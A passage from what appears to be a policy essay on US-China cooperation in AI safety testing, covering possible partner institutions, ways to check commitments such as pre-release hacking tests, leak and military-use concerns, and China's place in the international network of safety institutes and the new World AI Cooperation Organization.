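On the Chinese side, those testers could come from Shanghai AI Lab, but the CAC would also have to be involved because it can keep a model off the market. The usual objection to working with a censor is weaker here, since the two sides would be discussing one incident, not how to filter text. The choice is harder on the American side. The National Security Agency handles classified evaluations of models' hacking abilities, but China would hardly welcome contact with an intelligence agency. The US centre would be more acceptable, but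 it may not have enough staff.

### Negotiating a commitment

Only the Foreign Ministry, a vice-premier or Xi can negotiate a commitment that binds the Chinese government. CnAISDA and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance cannot make commitments for the state, but they can help beforehand by finding out which subjects are worth official time. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) draws on seven years of unofficial US-China dialogue about AI and national security, and identifies cyberattacks and biological risks as shared concerns.

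Testers can also tell negotiators whether anyone could check a promise. The Shenzhen agreement on military decisions is welcome but hard to check, because an outsider can't tell whether an officer weighed a machine's advice or just pressed a button. A promise to run an agreed hacking test before releasing a model's weights would be much easier to check, because the other country's testers could run the same test once the weights were public and compare the results.

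If the two governments return to the idea of developers policing themselves, CAICT's industry alliance is the obvious Chinese contact because it already collects companies' safety commitments. It is weak on follow-up, so American negotiators should ask for evidence from each company rather than another list of signatures.

### Objections to engagement

The most serious worry is that cooperation could help China's military or its censors, which is why Elmgren and Guest advised against Peng Cheng Lab and the CAC as partners. Limiting the topics helps more against censorship than against military use, because testers normally discuss how to get the best performance out of a hacking agent, and an army could use that advice. Such advice should stay out of any exchange with China, even if this makes the comparison somewhat worse.

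Sensitive methods could also leak. Testers who discuss only their published work give away little, but they may still reveal unwritten skills, such as how to word instructions so that a model performs at its best. Attackers could use those skills too.

The Chinese side also has reason to worry about leaks. Former American officials have recommended the talks as a way to learn about China's vulnerabilities, which gives Chinese laboratories a good reason to say less.

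Inviting named individuals helps a foreign institute protect its reputation. It could invite Xu Wei to discuss how AI agents make catastrophic decisions without forming a partnership that ties it to everything Tsinghua University does. This does less to protect the institute's secrets. Given the party's influence over universities, no Chinese scientist can credibly promise to keep information from the state, so foreign testers should share only what they would be willing to let the Chinese government read.

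Others suspect that the talks are for show. The September summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though analysts valued the resulting working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to talk regularly. That seems right for a crisis channel, since people who have spoken before are less likely to misread each other, but it is a weaker argument for large conferences. A fair test of the new dialogue is whether, by its next round, the two governments have agreed on what counts as an incident and who answers the other side's calls.

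As long as AI stays within the trade consultations, either government could suspend the safety talks to gain leverage over tariffs, a risk these safeguards don't address. Direct contact between testers would be more likely to survive a trade dispute if it had begun outside those consultations.

### China and the international network

China remains outside the ten-member network of institutes. The best argument for inviting a Chinese body is that Chinese companies release powerful models that people in every member country can download. British, American and Japanese testers already study these models, and Chinese testers could help them explain odd results, especially in Chinese. Collaborating on the network's current work on logs, benchmarks and comparable results would also reveal fewer secrets than a joint study of biological weapons.

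Exclusion also has a diplomatic downside. 曾 (2026) reported in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* that Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected in November to closed and exclusive groups in AI. She was responding to a question about an American supply-chain agreement with nine countries, but Chinese officials could easily make the same objection to the network.

The argument against full membership for a Chinese body is that it could reduce access to models. American developers would worry more about leaks between governments, and some might stop showing unreleased models to the British institute, in which case Britain would lose more than it gained. The US centre, whose focus areas include competition with China, might also leave the network or take even less part in joint tests.

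CnAISDA would be a strange choice for a network of technical organisations because it has no known testers of its own. But Chinese officials might not allow a laboratory to take part without it. CnAISDA could therefore accept the invitation and Shanghai AI Lab or the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute could send the staff, an arrangement modelled on France's INESIA.

The network could try this with a single exercise on an open-weight model, publishing the results and giving no access to members' confidential discussions. It has been flexible before, letting Chinese experts join meetings as individuals. If the exercise went badly, the network would lose only a few months' work.

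### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization, founded in Shanghai in July 2026, is a poor substitute for the network. It has more official standing than CnAISDA, but it has no Western founders, so it would offer a British or American tester few existing partners.

The United States is unlikely to join the new organisation. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned that even the dialogue with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). In September, China's Foreign Ministry gave the central role in AI governance to the United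 Nations rather than the new organisation (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026).

The organisation could be more useful to developing countries that have no testers and expect to rely on Chinese open-weight models. Chinese laboratories could train these countries' staff and supply tests in languages that Western institutes neglect. But China would be promoting the models while helping to judge them. A member country could protect itself by asking for the tests and full records as well as the scores, and rerunning some of the tests on its own computers.
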